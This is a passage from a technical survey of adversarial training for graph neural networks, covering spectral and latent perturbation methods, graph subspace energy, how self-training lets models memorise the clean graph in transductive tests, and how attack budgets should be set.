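Shifting all $n$ values by this amount has exactly the same effect on the node. For a node with evidence 0.2 and two neighbours at 0.5, adding an edge to a node at −2.0 is equivalent to shifting each value by −0.6. With twenty neighbours at 0.5, the equivalent shift is only −0.11, and with one it is −0.78.

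A model that withstands feature shifts of up to 0.2 would therefore withstand this edge at the well-connected node but not at the other two. Small feature changes are a fair substitute for edge changes where each neighbour has little influence, but a poor substitute at nodes with few edges, which are the easiest to attack.

A larger $\epsilon$ doesn't solve the problem, because feature perturbations usually have a limit on the change at each node but not on the number of nodes changed. If every feature may shift by 0.6, the attacker can lower the average by 0.6 at every node in the graph, whereas one inserted edge changes the averages of only two nodes. A perturbation set large enough to imitate one harmful edge therefore also contains changes far worse than any attacker with a small edge budget could make, and training against all of them may force the model to discard useful information.

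Feature perturbation also leaves every edge and edge weight unchanged from the clean graph. Training adds no false neighbours, so there is little pressure on the model to learn to rely less on a node's neighbours.

### Hidden layers and spectra

Jin and Zhang moved the perturbation into the network, first in *Latent Adversarial Training of Graph Convolution Networks* (2019) and then in a longer paper of 2021. Their method adds a bounded change $\zeta$ to the hidden representation $H$ that one layer passes to the next. If $g_\theta$ stands for the remaining layers, latent adversarial training in its general form solves

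$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\zeta\|\le\epsilon}\ \sum_i \ell\left(g_\theta(H+\zeta,\ A)_i,\ y_i\right)$$

The hidden representation combines each node with its neighbours, so a change to it can reflect either altered features or altered edges. In the averaging layer, inserting an edge between two nodes changes exactly two rows of $H$, and a suitable $\zeta$ can reproduce that change. But a two-layer network uses the new edge again in its second layer, where latent training still passes messages along the clean graph. The size problem also remains, because an inserted edge changes the hidden representation most at nodes with few neighbours.

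Li and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network*, approximated the adjacency matrix by a small number of its spectral components and perturbed these components instead of individual edges. Unlike Deng or Feng, they explicitly aimed to defend against changes to the graph's structure. To limit the changes at each node, they applied single-node attacks to one target after another, which Gosch and colleagues consider naive and computationally demanding.

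Spectral components describe patterns across the whole graph. A singular value gives the strength of one pattern, and the corresponding singular vectors specify which nodes take part in it. For an undirected graph, the singular values are the absolute values of the adjacency matrix's eigenvalues. The largest singular values usually reflect broad structure, such as densely connected communities.

To represent a new edge between unconnected parts of a graph, a spectral perturbation must change the singular vectors as well as the singular values. For example, a graph with four nodes joined in two separate pairs, 1–2 and 3–4, has four singular values of 1. Raising each value to 1.1 gives both edges a weight of 1.1 but doesn't connect the pairs. Adding an edge between nodes 2 and 3 changes the singular values to about 1.62, 1.62, 0.62 and 0.62, but it also changes the singular vectors.

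A harmful edge flip can also have little effect on a spectral measure. One flip changes two entries of the adjacency matrix, which limits the sum of the squared changes in all the singular values to 2. If a change of that size were spread evenly over Cora's 2,708 singular values, each would shift by about 0.03, even if the flip changed a prediction. Spectral perturbations model many changes scattered across the graph more naturally than a few well-chosen edge changes at one node.

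Later work has mostly treated these methods as a separate line of research. Gosch and colleagues classify the methods by Deng and by Feng as defences against changes to features, and the methods by Jin and Zhang and by Li as defences against changes to both features and structure. All four groups evaluated their models with the test nodes present during training, so the robustness results do not show how well the models would protect new nodes. Gosch and colleagues count only two earlier papers on structural attacks that trained directly on the min-max objective for edges, both by Xu and colleagues.

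### Graph subspace energy

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization*, returned to the spectrum and tested their method with the test nodes absent during training. They sort the singular values from largest to smallest, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_n$, and define the graph subspace energy (GSE) as the sum over a chosen range:

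$$\mathrm{GSE}(A, \beta_1, \beta_2) = \sum_{i=k_1+1}^{k_2} \sigma_i(A), \qquad k_1 = \lfloor\beta_1 n\rfloor,\quad k_2 = \lfloor\beta_2 n\rfloor$$

With $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, the sum covers all the singular values and equals the graph energy, an older measure of graph structure. A narrower range can leave out the largest values, for example, which describe the main communities.

The evidence that GSE indicates stability is experimental. Liu and colleagues attacked Cora, Cora-ML and Citeseer with increasing budgets and found that GSE rose as the attack became stronger and accuracy fell. The PR-BCD and LR-BCD attacks both increased the singular values within part of the range. Liu and colleagues conclude that a graph with a high GSE is likely to be damaging, and that training should therefore seek such graphs. They leave a theoretical explanation to future work.

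The number of added edges is a simpler, partial explanation for the correlation. The squares of the singular values add up to the number of ones in the adjacency matrix. An attack that adds 10% more edges therefore raises this sum by 10%, whichever nodes it connects. GSE also does not use features or labels, so it cannot distinguish an edge between two papers on the same subject from an edge that misleads the model.

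Adding an edge does not always raise the energy, either. The two separate pairs in the four-node example have an energy of 4. Joining nodes 2 and 3 raises it to about 4.47, but then joining nodes 1 and 4 to close the loop lowers it back to 4. GSE may still be useful as a statistical signal on large graphs, but it does not directly measure damage.

Liu and colleagues add GSE to the inner maximisation, in a method they call AT-GSE:

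$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\tilde{A}\in B(A)}\left\{L_{\mathrm{GNN}}(\theta, \tilde{A}, X, Y) + \gamma\,\mathrm{GSE}(\tilde{A}, \beta_1, \beta_2)\right\}$$

The attack thus looks for a graph that has both a high loss and a high GSE, with $\gamma$ setting the balance. GSE does not depend on the model's parameters, so it only influences which graph the model trains on. After a warm-up on the clean graph, the method repeats these steps in every epoch:

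1. Change the adjacency matrix in the direction that raises the model's loss.
2. Decompose the result into singular values and vectors.
3. Keep the largest $k_1$ singular values, add a constant $\alpha$ to the next $k_2-k_1$ and discard the rest.
4. Rebuild the matrix from these values and the original vectors. Repeat from step 1 until the attack reaches its stopping condition.
5. Update the model on the resulting graph, then attack a validation graph in the same way to decide whether to save the parameters.

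The limit on $\alpha$ comes from the Hoffman–Wielandt inequality. If the attack changes at most $\Delta$ entries of the adjacency matrix by 1 each, and $E$ is the matrix of changes, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \left(\sigma_i(A+E) - \sigma_i(A)\right)^2 \le \|E\|_F^2 \le \Delta$$

Shifting all $n$ singular values by $\alpha$ makes the left side $n\alpha^2$, which suggests $\alpha \le \sqrt{\Delta/n}$. The version of Cora that Liu and colleagues use has 10,556 ones in its adjacency matrix, so a budget of 10% would allow an $\alpha$ of up to about 0.62.

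This is a rough guide to the size of the shift and does not ensure that the new matrix lies within the budget. Every graph within the budget satisfies the inequality, but a matrix can satisfy it without being such a graph. The rebuilt matrix generally has fractional weights on many pairs of nodes, and discarding the smallest singular values changes it further. The published algorithm does not round the weights to whole edges or project them onto the budget. In practice, the model trains on distorted versions of the graph rather than the worst graphs in $B(A)$ that the objective calls for.

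#### Approximating the decomposition

A full singular value decomposition takes too much time and memory on large graphs. On a random graph of 1,000 nodes, it took 3.9 seconds per epoch, and on PubMed the original method ran out of memory on a 40 GB graphics processor. Liu and colleagues therefore tested two approximations.

Randomised SVD multiplies the adjacency matrix by a random matrix with only $k_2+p$ columns, where $p$ is a small safety margin such as 5. The product captures most of the strong patterns. One or two further multiplications by the adjacency matrix improve the approximation, and the method then decomposes a much smaller matrix. On the random graph, this took 0.1 seconds per epoch. The shift still applies to the middle range of singular values, and Liu and colleagues expected this to help against attacks with local limits.

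The Nyström method needs no decomposition of the whole matrix. It picks $k$ nodes at random, takes their columns $C$ from the adjacency matrix and the small block $W$ that describes the edges among them, and computes

$$\hat{A} = C\,W^{\dagger}\,C^{\top}$$

where $W^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that also exists when $W$ has none. It then multiplies $\hat{A}$ by $\alpha$. This took 0.05 seconds per epoch and made training on PubMed possible. Liu and colleagues expected this version to work better against attacks with only a global budget, since it changes the broad structure of the graph.

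The Nyström version is even less like a search for harmful edges. Its random approximation blurs the graph, and multiplying all the weights by the same number does not single out any edge. If this version improves robustness, it may do so mainly by keeping the model from relying on fine details of the graph.

#### Results on new nodes

Liu and colleagues obtained most of their best results with GPRGNN, a GNN that learns how much weight to give to nodes at each distance. On Cora, the highest clean accuracy among the directly trained GPRGNNs was 81.3%, compared with 83.4% for AT-GSE, 85.4% for its version with randomised SVD and 84.7% for its version with Nyström. Because of these differences, it is important to separate clean accuracy from robustness.

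Under an LR-BCD attack with a 25% budget, the version with randomised SVD scored 73.6%, compared with 69.6% for a GPRGNN trained directly against LR-BCD. Both models lost 11.8 points from their clean accuracy, so the whole advantage came from higher clean accuracy. Under PR-BCD, however, the Nyström version lost only 8.4 points, while the models trained against LR-BCD and PR-BCD lost 13.8 and 17.9, so the method did seem to make the model more resistant to this attack.

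The next table compares these results with those of Gosch and colleagues, who trained directly on attacked edges. Their results are in the columns marked 2023, and those of Liu and colleagues are in the columns marked 2024. All figures are accuracies on new nodes after an attack with a 25% budget. The last three columns are for GPRGNN, and direct training used the same attack as the test. The table includes only the Nyström version of AT-GSE because only that version has results on all four graphs. WikiCS is a network of Wikipedia articles on computer science.

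| Graph and attack | Undefended GCN, 2023 | Undefended GCN, 2024 | Direct training, 2023 | Direct training, 2024 | AT-GSE, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, LR-BCD | 47.9% | 59.9% | 70.0% | 69.6% | 73.2% |
| Cora, PR-BCD | 44.1% | 56.1% | 66.3% | 63.1% | 76.3% |
| Citeseer, LR-BCD | 45.3% | 53.7% | 70.1% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Citeseer, PR-BCD | 38.0% | 48.2% | 64.3% | 60.9% | 73.1% |
| PubMed, LR-BCD | 52.8% | 62.0% | 74.7% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
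| PubMed, PR-BCD | 39.3% | 47.3% | 68.8% | 64.5% | 66.3% |
| WikiCS, LR-BCD | 35.4% | 39.9% | 62.8% | 61.9% | 61.5% |
| WikiCS, PR-BCD | 30.2% | 36.9% | 54.1% | 61.9% | 61.5% |

In the 2024 tests, AT-GSE was clearly ahead on Cora and Citeseer, especially under PR-BCD. It had little or no advantage on PubMed and was slightly behind on WikiCS, where a GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD reached 63.4% under PR-BCD.

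The 2023 and 2024 tests are not directly comparable because the 2024 attacks did less damage with the same nominal budget. The undefended GCN kept 4 to 12 points more accuracy under attack in 2024, although its clean accuracy was slightly lower on all four graphs. Direct edge training still scored lower in 2024 than in 2023 in seven of the eight rows. The random splits differ, but this pattern suggests that the 2024 experiments understate what direct edge training can achieve. A gain over the 2024 baselines is therefore weaker evidence than a gain over the 2023 models under the same attack.

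Some of the undefended baselines are also unreliable. Liu and colleagues report that an undefended GPRGNN has a clean accuracy on Citeseer of 74.4% in one comparison and 63.6% in another. AT-GSE reached 76.5%, so it gained about 2 or 13 points, depending on which baseline is used. On a synthetic graph whose edges mostly join nodes of different classes, AT-GSE raised clean accuracy from 61.5% to 90.4%. But Gosch and colleagues obtained about 86% from an undefended GPRGNN on a similar synthetic graph, so most of that gain is probably due to a poorly trained baseline.

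A simpler variant is a better test of whether GSE itself is useful. It makes random edge changes within the budget and trains on the graph with the highest GSE, without a gradient attack. On Cora with a 25% budget, this model scored 73.3% under LR-BCD and 70.3% under PR-BCD, better than either directly trained GPRGNN. On Citeseer with a 5% budget, it scored 68.3% under LR-BCD, compared with 73.0% for direct training. The Cora result could mean that selecting by GSE finds useful training graphs, or that random edge changes alone were enough to beat these baselines. Training on random graphs chosen without regard to GSE would distinguish the two explanations.

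The expected division between the approximations held only partly. Nyström did better than randomised SVD under PR-BCD with a 25% budget on Cora, Citeseer and Cora-ML. Under LR-BCD with the same budget, randomised SVD led by about one point or less on Cora and Citeseer, but on Cora-ML it scored 70.1%, compared with 72.8% for Nyström.

### Perturbations from a learned generator

Another way to avoid a new search at every step is to train a second network to propose the edge changes. *AdvSynGNN* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator that takes the features of two nodes and outputs a probability $P_{ij}$ of flipping the edge between them. The classifier trains on the resulting weighted graph. Projected gradient attacks use the same relaxation, but they optimise a separate variable for each pair, whereas here one shared network produces all the flip weights. A third network, the discriminator,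 penalises graphs that look unrealistic. In principle, the generator could reuse what it has learned about harmful edges from one step to the next.

The published evidence does not show that this method defends against attacks. Fu and colleagues tested robustness by adding and deleting edges at random. When 5% of the edges in a protein network were deleted and another 5% added, their model's ROC-AUC, a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, fell by 2.05%, compared with 7.95% for a GCN. But random changes are much weaker than an attack, and the model differs from a GCN in several ways besides its adversarial training. Removing the generator lowered clean accuracy on the same network from 86.4% to 84.3%, which is evidence of regularisation more than of defence.

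The reported training statistics raise further doubts. Fu and colleagues report an average entropy of 0.69 to 0.73 for the flip probabilities, but the entropy of a yes-or-no choice cannot exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. An average close to that maximum would mean that nearly every $P_{ij}$ is about 0.5, which would give nearly every candidate pair a weight of about 0.5, whether or not it had an edge. The training graph would then contain almost no information about the original. They also report spectral norms of 1.27 to 1.51 for a symmetrically normalised adjacency matrix, whose norm cannot exceed 1.

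## Memorising the clean graph

Xu and colleagues reduced error under attack on Cora by six points, an encouraging start for adversarial training against edge attacks. On Citeseer, with the same 5% budget, the error fell from 36.0% to 32.2%. They trained with 140 labelled papers on Cora and 120 on Citeseer, tested on 1,000 other papers, and averaged over five random splits. They doubled the adversarially trained model's hidden layer from 16 to 32 units to give it more capacity.

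They then varied the budget in both the training and the attack. The table gives the error on Cora's test papers.

| Training budget | No attack | 5% attack | 10% attack | 15% attack | 20% attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 18.1% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 36.7% | 40.2% |
| 5% | 18.2% | 22.0% | 32.1% | 36.2% | 40.1% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 23.9% | 26.4% | 33.4% | 36.3% |
| 15% | 20.2% | 24.8% | 27.7% | 29.7% | 36.3% |
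| 20% | 21.3% | 26.5% | 31.0% | 32.9% | 33.5% |

For every attack budget, the model trained with the same budget had the lowest error. But training with a 5% budget reduced the error by 5.9 points under a 5% attack and by only 0.6 points under a 10% attack. Larger training budgets raised the error on the clean graph, and Xu and colleagues recommended 10% as a compromise.

A flaw in the test makes all these numbers hard to interpret. The 1,000 test papers and their citations were in the graph during training. Only the papers' labels were missing, and the training procedure filled them in with predictions.

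### The same graph in training and testing

In the transductive setting, a single graph has $n$ nodes, $m$ of which have labels, and the task is to label the rest. During training, the model may use the features and edges of every node, including the test nodes. This setting suits, for example, a librarian who has classified 140 papers by hand and only wants labels for the other papers in the same collection. Cora, Citeseer and PubMed were designed for this task.

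The number of errors on the clean graph is

$$L_{0/1}(f_\theta) = \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \ell_{0/1}\left(f_\theta(G)_i,\ y_i\right)$$

where $\ell_{0/1}$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. An evasion attack replaces $G$ with the permitted graph that causes the most errors:

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}(f_\theta) = \max_{\tilde{G}\in B(G)}\ \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \ell_{0/1}\left(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i,\ y_i\right)$$

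This attack creates a problem in the transductive setting. The defender has the clean graph, and only the attack changes it between training and testing. The defender can therefore undo every change without losing any genuine information.

Researchers studying other kinds of attack had noticed the problem earlier. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022), which studies attackers who add new nodes, argues that testing evasion attacks requires inductive learning, in which the test nodes are absent during training. The Graph Robustness Benchmark had adopted the same setting in 2021. But the eight earlier papers on adversarial training for GNNs that Gosch and colleagues list all used the transductive setting.

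### A defence that looks up the clean graph

Gosch and colleagues show how bad the problem is with a deliberately trivial defence, which works with any GNN $f_\theta$. It stores the clean graph $G$ during training. At test time, it throws away whatever graph it receives and runs the GNN on the stored one. If $\tilde{f}_\theta$ denotes the GNN with this memory added, then

$$\tilde{f}_\theta(\tilde{G}) = f_\theta(G) \quad \text{for every } \tilde{G}\in B(G)$$

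Proposition 1 states that this defence is perfectly robust and costs no accuracy:

$$L_{0/1}(f_\theta) = L_{0/1}(\tilde{f}_\theta) = L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\tilde{f}_\theta)$$

The proof is immediate, because the output of $\tilde{f}_\theta$ doesn't depend on the attacked graph. If it memorised the clean graph, the ordinary GCN of Xu and colleagues would have an error of about 18% on Cora even if the attacker rewired the whole network. Their best adversarially trained model had an error of 22.0% when the attacker changed 5% of the edges.

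Proposition 1 holds for any GNN, attack and budget, provided the defender has a clean copy of the test graph and can match its nodes to those in the attacked version. The transductive setting guarantees both conditions.

Proposition 2 concerns the min-max problem that adversarial training tries to solve. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters with the fewest errors on the clean graph, and suppose that the perturbation set contains the clean graph itself, so $G\in B(G)$. Then

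$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\tilde{f}_{\theta^*}) = \min_\theta L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\tilde{f}_\theta) \le \min_\theta L_{\mathrm{adv}}(f_\theta)$$

The best ordinary model with the memory added withstands attacks at least as well as the best model that adversarial training could find with the same architecture.

To prove this, note that the attacker may leave the graph unchanged. The worst-case error of a model is therefore never lower than its clean error, so $L_{0/1}(f_\theta) \le L_{\mathrm{adv}}(f_\theta)$ for every $\theta$. The same inequality holds between the minima of the two sides. By Proposition 1, $L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\tilde{f}_\theta) = L_{0/1}(f_\theta)$ for every $\theta$, so $\theta^*$ minimises both. Putting these facts together gives

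$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\tilde{f}_{\theta^*}) = \min_\theta L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\tilde{f}_\theta) = \min_\theta L_{0/1}(f_\theta) \le \min_\theta L_{\mathrm{adv}}(f_\theta)$$

The assumption that $G\in B(G)$ is harmless, since all the usual budgets allow the attacker to make no changes. The assumption that training finds $\theta^*$ is much stronger. $L_{0/1}$ counts errors on the test nodes, and the defender doesn't have their labels, so no training procedure can minimise it directly. Proposition 2 thus compares two ideal solutions without providing a way to find either. Proposition 1 doesn't need this second assumption, and it is enough to show that a model can pass a transductive robustness test even if it can't handle a single malicious edge.

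### How predicted labels leak the clean graph

Nobody had proposed this lookup as a serious defence, and the GCN of Xu and colleagues contains no stored copy of the graph. But training can give a network a similar memory through self-training, a standard way of learning from unlabelled data. It has three steps:

1. Train a first model $f_{\theta'}$ in the ordinary way on the $m$ labelled nodes.
2. Use this model to predict labels for the other $n-m$ nodes. These predictions are called pseudo-labels.
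3. Train a second model from scratch on all $n$ nodes, with true labels where they exist and pseudo-labels elsewhere.

Combined with adversarial training, the objective for the second model becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\tilde{G}\in B(G)} \left\{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i,\ y_i\right) + \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i,\ f_{\theta'}(G)_i\right)\right\}$$

The second sum causes the leak. It runs over the unlabelled nodes, which in the transductive setting include the test nodes. The second model takes the attacked graph $\tilde{G}$ as input, but its target is the first model's prediction on the clean graph $G$. It therefore learns to reproduce the prediction that an ordinary model makes for each test node when there is no attack.

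In the earlier averaging-layer examples, one node has evidence −0.2 and a single neighbour at 1.0. On the clean graph, the average is 0.4, so the first model predicts class A, although the node's own features point to class B. If an attacker deletes the edge, an ordinary model's prediction changes to B. Self-training, however, pairs the node's features with the label A. A paper in Cora has 1,433 features, so a network with enough capacity can learn such pairs for individual papers, and it will then predict A with or without the edge. The model therefore keeps the benefit of the clean neighbour even after the edge is deleted.

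The maximum also covers both sums, so the attacks during training target the test nodes as well as the labelled ones. Before the test, the model has already trained on attacks against the same nodes, with the predictions on the clean graph as labels.

Xu and colleagues do not mention pseudo-labels when they describe their robust training, but their loss sums over every node in the graph, so it needs a label for each. According to the instructions in their published code, *GCN ADV Train*, users have to train an ordinary model first to obtain the predicted labels. The script for that model, *train.py*, saves a file with the true labels of the training nodes and the model's predictions for all the others. On Cora, the file contains 140 true labels and 2,568 pseudo-labels (about 95% of the total), including those for all 1,000 test papers.

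### Separating self-training from adversarial training

If the robustness comes from pseudo-labels, self-training should provide most of it without attacks during training. Gosch and colleagues tested this on Cora in the transductive setting by training a GCN four ways: normally, with adversarial training alone, with self-training alone, and with both. The adversarial training used projected gradient attacks that changed 10% of the edges.

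Most of the gain in robust accuracy came from self-training, and adding adversarial training raised robust accuracy only slightly more. Adversarial training alone could make the model less robust than normal training did. Gosch and colleagues found the same pattern with other architectures, with a training budget of 5%, and on Citeseer.

They call the harm from adversarial training alone surprising and do not explain it. One possible reason is that without pseudo-labels, the training attack can target only the labelled nodes. If the attacker may change 10% of all the edges in Cora, it can direct about 540 changes at 140 papers, or nearly four per paper. The average paper has only about four edges, so the attack can disrupt most of the neighbourhoods the model is supposed to learn from. In the test, the attacker has to spread the same budget over many more nodes. With pseudo-labels, the training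 attack also has to cover the whole graph, so its damage to each neighbourhood is closer to the damage in the test.

Self-training can still be a useful defence. Learning from more nodes can help a model without memorisation, and self-training also improves robustness on new nodes, where it can't leak information about the test. But a transductive test can't separate this benefit from memorisation, so the six-point gain that Xu and colleagues reported on Cora is weak evidence that training on attacked graphs teaches a GCN to resist attacks.

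### Perfect robustness in practice

A GCN can't fully exploit the leak, because every layer mixes a node's representation with those of its neighbours, whether or not the edges are genuine. Gosch and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with GPRGNN, which can learn to give the neighbours little weight. They combined self-training with a training attack that could make as many changes as the graph has edges, a budget of 100%.

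The table gives the accuracy of the resulting models on three transductive benchmarks. The attacks in the test also had a budget of 100%.

| Attack in the test | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 81.8% | 71.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 81.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| PR-BCD | 81.4% | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| Greedy version of PR-BCD | 80.7% | 81.0% | 71.0% |
| Greedy attack, one edge at a time | 80.6% | 80.9% | 71.0% |

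No attack lowered GPRGNN's accuracy by more than 1.4 points, while a GCN trained in the same way lost accuracy rapidly as the attack became stronger. By this test alone, GPRGNN would seem to have solved the problem of edge attacks.

Gosch and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting. During training, the attack changes so many edges that they are almost useless for predicting the targets, while the features and pseudo-labels stay the same. The easiest way to lower the loss is then to ignore the edges and memorise which pseudo-label goes with which features. In effect, GPRGNN becomes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that classifies each node by its own features and so is unaffected by changes to the edges.

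Kipf and Welling found that an MLP trained only on Cora's 140 labelled papers reached 55.1% accuracy, so the features of those papers are not enough to reach 82.0% clean accuracy without citations. The additional information came from the first model, which used the clean citations to produce the pseudo-labels.

This kind of robustness would help little with a paper added to the network later. The new paper has no stored pseudo-label, and the model has learned to ignore citations, so it would have to classify the paper by its words alone. A deployed system would therefore lose the main advantage of a GNN for the sake of a better benchmark score.

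### Testing on new nodes

The remedy is to test on nodes that the model has not seen. In the inductive setting, the model trains on a graph $G$, and the test takes place on a different graph $G'$ that contains a set $I$ of new nodes. The worst-case error is now an average over the graphs that could arise:

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}(f_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(G',\,y')\sim\mathcal{D}(G,\,y)}\left[\max_{\tilde{G}'\in B(G')}\ \sum_{i\in I} \ell_{0/1}\left(f_\theta(\tilde{G}')_i,\ y'_i\right)\right]$$

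Here $\mathcal{D}(G, y)$ is the distribution of future graphs and their labels, given the training graph and its labels. The attacker sees the sampled graph and then changes it within the budget. The defender has to choose $\theta$ before the graph is sampled.

This definition covers several situations. A citation network grows as new papers arrive with their own references, while the old papers remain. In a social network, the existing part changes too, because people form and break contacts and their labels may change, for instance when an honest account starts sending spam. The test can then include old nodes as well as new ones. In other applications, the test graph is completely separate from the training graph, as in the artificial payment networks that Heijmans and colleagues generated for their study of money laundering.

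Memorising the training graph fails in all these cases. In a growing network, replacing the test graph with the stored one would remove the papers that need labels. The defender could add the new papers to the stored graph without their citations, but the model would then have to classify them from their features alone and would lose accuracy on clean graphs. If the defender keeps the new citations, the attacker can tamper with them. In a changing network, the stored graph is out of date, and restoring it would undo genuine changes along with malicious ones. If the test graph is completely new, the stored graph is irrelevant.

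Neither proposition holds in this setting, because both require $\tilde{f}_\theta$ to receive a graph that only the attacker has changed. A defender who wants high accuracy on both clean and attacked graphs now needs a model that uses unfamiliar edges well while limiting the damage any of them can do, which is what adversarial training was supposed to produce.

Gosch and colleagues made ordinary benchmarks inductive by removing the validation and test nodes from the graph during training. They added each group back only when they evaluated the model on it. They drew 20 labelled nodes per class for training and another 20 per class for validation, and set aside 10% of all nodes for the test. The remaining nodes stayed in the training graph without labels. Self-training is harmless with this split because the pseudo-labels only cover nodes outside the test set. For OGB arXiv, they used the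 dataset's own split by date, which is closer to how a citation network grows.

### What the training graph still gives away

An inductive test on a growing graph still contains the old nodes and the edges between them. If the old nodes come first in the adjacency matrix, the clean test graph has the form

$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} A_{\mathrm{old}} & C \\ C^{\top} & N \end{pmatrix}$$

where $A_{\mathrm{old}}$ contains the edges among the old nodes, $C$ those between old and new nodes, and $N$ those among the new nodes. The defender has a clean copy of $A_{\mathrm{old}}$ from training. A defence could therefore put this block back before making its predictions, which would undo every change between two old nodes. The attacker would have spent part of the budget on nothing.

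*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi et al., 2025) makes this point when describing an attack that searches for harmful edges with an evolutionary algorithm. The search therefore only proposes changes to edges that have at least one end at a node under attack. If the test nodes make up 10% of the graph, this excludes about 81% of all pairs. Some of the excluded changes could do harm. For example, in a two-layer GCN, a false edge between two old papers affects a new paper that cites one of them.

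The restriction does not seem to weaken the attack. Combined with a rule that stops the search from proposing further changes aimed at already misclassified nodes, it lowered a GCN's accuracy after the attack from 48.3% to 42.0% on Cora-ML with a 10% budget. The new nodes' edges evidently give the attacker enough options. If other strong attacks also concentrate on these edges, the remaining leak is probably small, although its size will depend on the graph and the attack. Repeating the test with $A_{\mathrm{old}}$ restored and comparing the two accuracies could measure the leak.

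Whether restoring the old edges counts as cheating depends on the application. The reference list of a published paper does not change, so a new citation between two old papers is either an error or an attack, and a sensible operator would remove it. In a social network, removing new edges between existing members would delete real friendships. A benchmark that represents a changing network should include genuine changes to the edges between old nodes, or restrict the attacker to edges at new nodes so that a stored copy of the clean graph gives no advantage.

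### When transductive tests make sense

Some researchers accept this criticism but still test evasion attacks transductively. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) acknowledges that many robust and self-trained GNNs exploit the flaw. It deals with conformal prediction, which gives each node a set of possible labels that is guaranteed to contain the true label with a chosen probability. To work out how large the sets must be, the defender computes scores on labelled calibration nodes. In the transductive setting, the defender computes them on the clean graph before the attack. In an inductive setting, the attacked test nodes also send messages to the calibration nodes and distort their scores, so the usual way of making the guarantee robust no longer applies easily. Testing transductively keeps the mathematics manageable but leaves open how well the guarantee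 would hold for new nodes.

If a real graph never changes and the defender has a reliable copy, memorising it is the right defence. The defender can run an ordinary GNN once, store the predictions and ignore later edits. Gosch and colleagues argue that robustness to evasion matters mainly where the data can change naturally, because an attacker can hide malicious changes only where genuine ones also occur.

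Poisoning attacks are different, because the attacker changes the graph before training. The defender never sees the clean graph and so cannot memorise it, even if the test nodes are present during training. A transductive test is then realistic, for example when a company wants to label all the accounts in a network that spammers have already infiltrated. Self-training is also legitimate, provided that the first model trains and predicts on the poisoned graph. Pseudo-labels from the clean graph would leak the same information as in an evasion test.

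## Which changes to the graph should count

Even in an inductive test, the results of adversarial training depend on the perturbation set. Training uses the original labels for every changed graph in this set. The model stays vulnerable to realistic attacks if the set is too small, but if it is too large, the model may learn to ignore useful edges or to keep a label that no longer fits the changed graph.

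The set of allowed changes affects how much weight a model must give a node's own evidence. Suppose a model adds a node's own evidence, multiplied by $w$, to the average evidence of its neighbours, multiplied by $1-w$, and predicts class A if the sum is positive. One node in class A has evidence 0.2 and two neighbours at 0.5, and the attacker may add edges to nodes with evidence −2.0. One false edge lowers the neighbours' average to −0.33, so $w$ must be above 0.625 to keep the right prediction. It must be above 0.79 for two false edges and above 0.87 for five.

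Another node in class A has evidence −0.2 and one neighbour with evidence 1.0. The model classifies this node correctly on the clean graph only if $w$ is below 0.83. A $w$ of 0.8 works for both nodes if the attacker can add at most two edges, but no value works for both if the attacker can add five. In that case, a model that withstands the attack on the first node misclassifies the second even without an attack.

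### How much a global budget permits

Most earlier work limited only the total number of changes to the graph. Gosch and colleagues argue that this is far too permissive. In their example, Cora-ML, a 5% budget allows 798 changes, although the average node has only 5.68 edges.

The figure of 798 counts every edge twice. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) lists 2,810 nodes and 15,962 edges for Cora-ML. Each undirected edge adds one to the degree of two nodes, so the average degree should be twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes. But 15,962 divided by 2,810 already gives the average degree of 5.68, so the 15,962 are entries in the adjacency matrix, two for each edge. Cora-ML therefore has 7,981 distinct edges, and 5% of them is 399. The same table counts each of Cora's 5,278 edges once.

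With the correction, the budget is about 70 times the average degree instead of 140. This is still enough to replace the neighbourhoods of many nodes, since most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three edges.

In their own experiments, Gosch and colleagues set the budget as a fraction $\varepsilon$ of half the sum of the attacked nodes' degrees. For a test set of 281 nodes with typical degrees, a 5% budget allows about 40 changes and a 25% budget about 200. Akhondzadeh and colleagues instead use a fraction of all edges with at least one end in the attacked set. Most neighbours of a test node are outside a small test set, so this definition allows nearly twice as many changes for the same percentage. Results from different papers may therefore not be comparable even when the stated budgets are the same.

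A budget of 200 changes is less than one per test node, but the attacker can concentrate them on a few nodes. When Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with PR-BCD, which has only a global budget, most of the nodes the attack misled had received more changes than they originally had edges. Attacks on a single node are usually limited to fewer changes than this.

### When an edit changes the right answer

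Few people would object to an attacker changing many edges if the correct label stayed the same. Whether it does is hard to tell on a real graph, so Gosch and colleagues generated synthetic graphs for which they could calculate the best label before and after any change. They compare a model with this reference:

| | Best label stays the same | Best label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction stays the same | Correct | Over-robust |
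| Prediction changes | Adversarial example | Correct, if there are two classes |

The table applies to nodes where the model agrees with the reference on the clean graph. Over-robustness means a prediction stays the same when it should change. Ordinary robust accuracy cannot detect this error because it compares every prediction with the original label. A model that always predicts class A has no adversarial examples, but it is over-robust wherever an edit changes the best label from A to B.

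#### Graphs with a known best label

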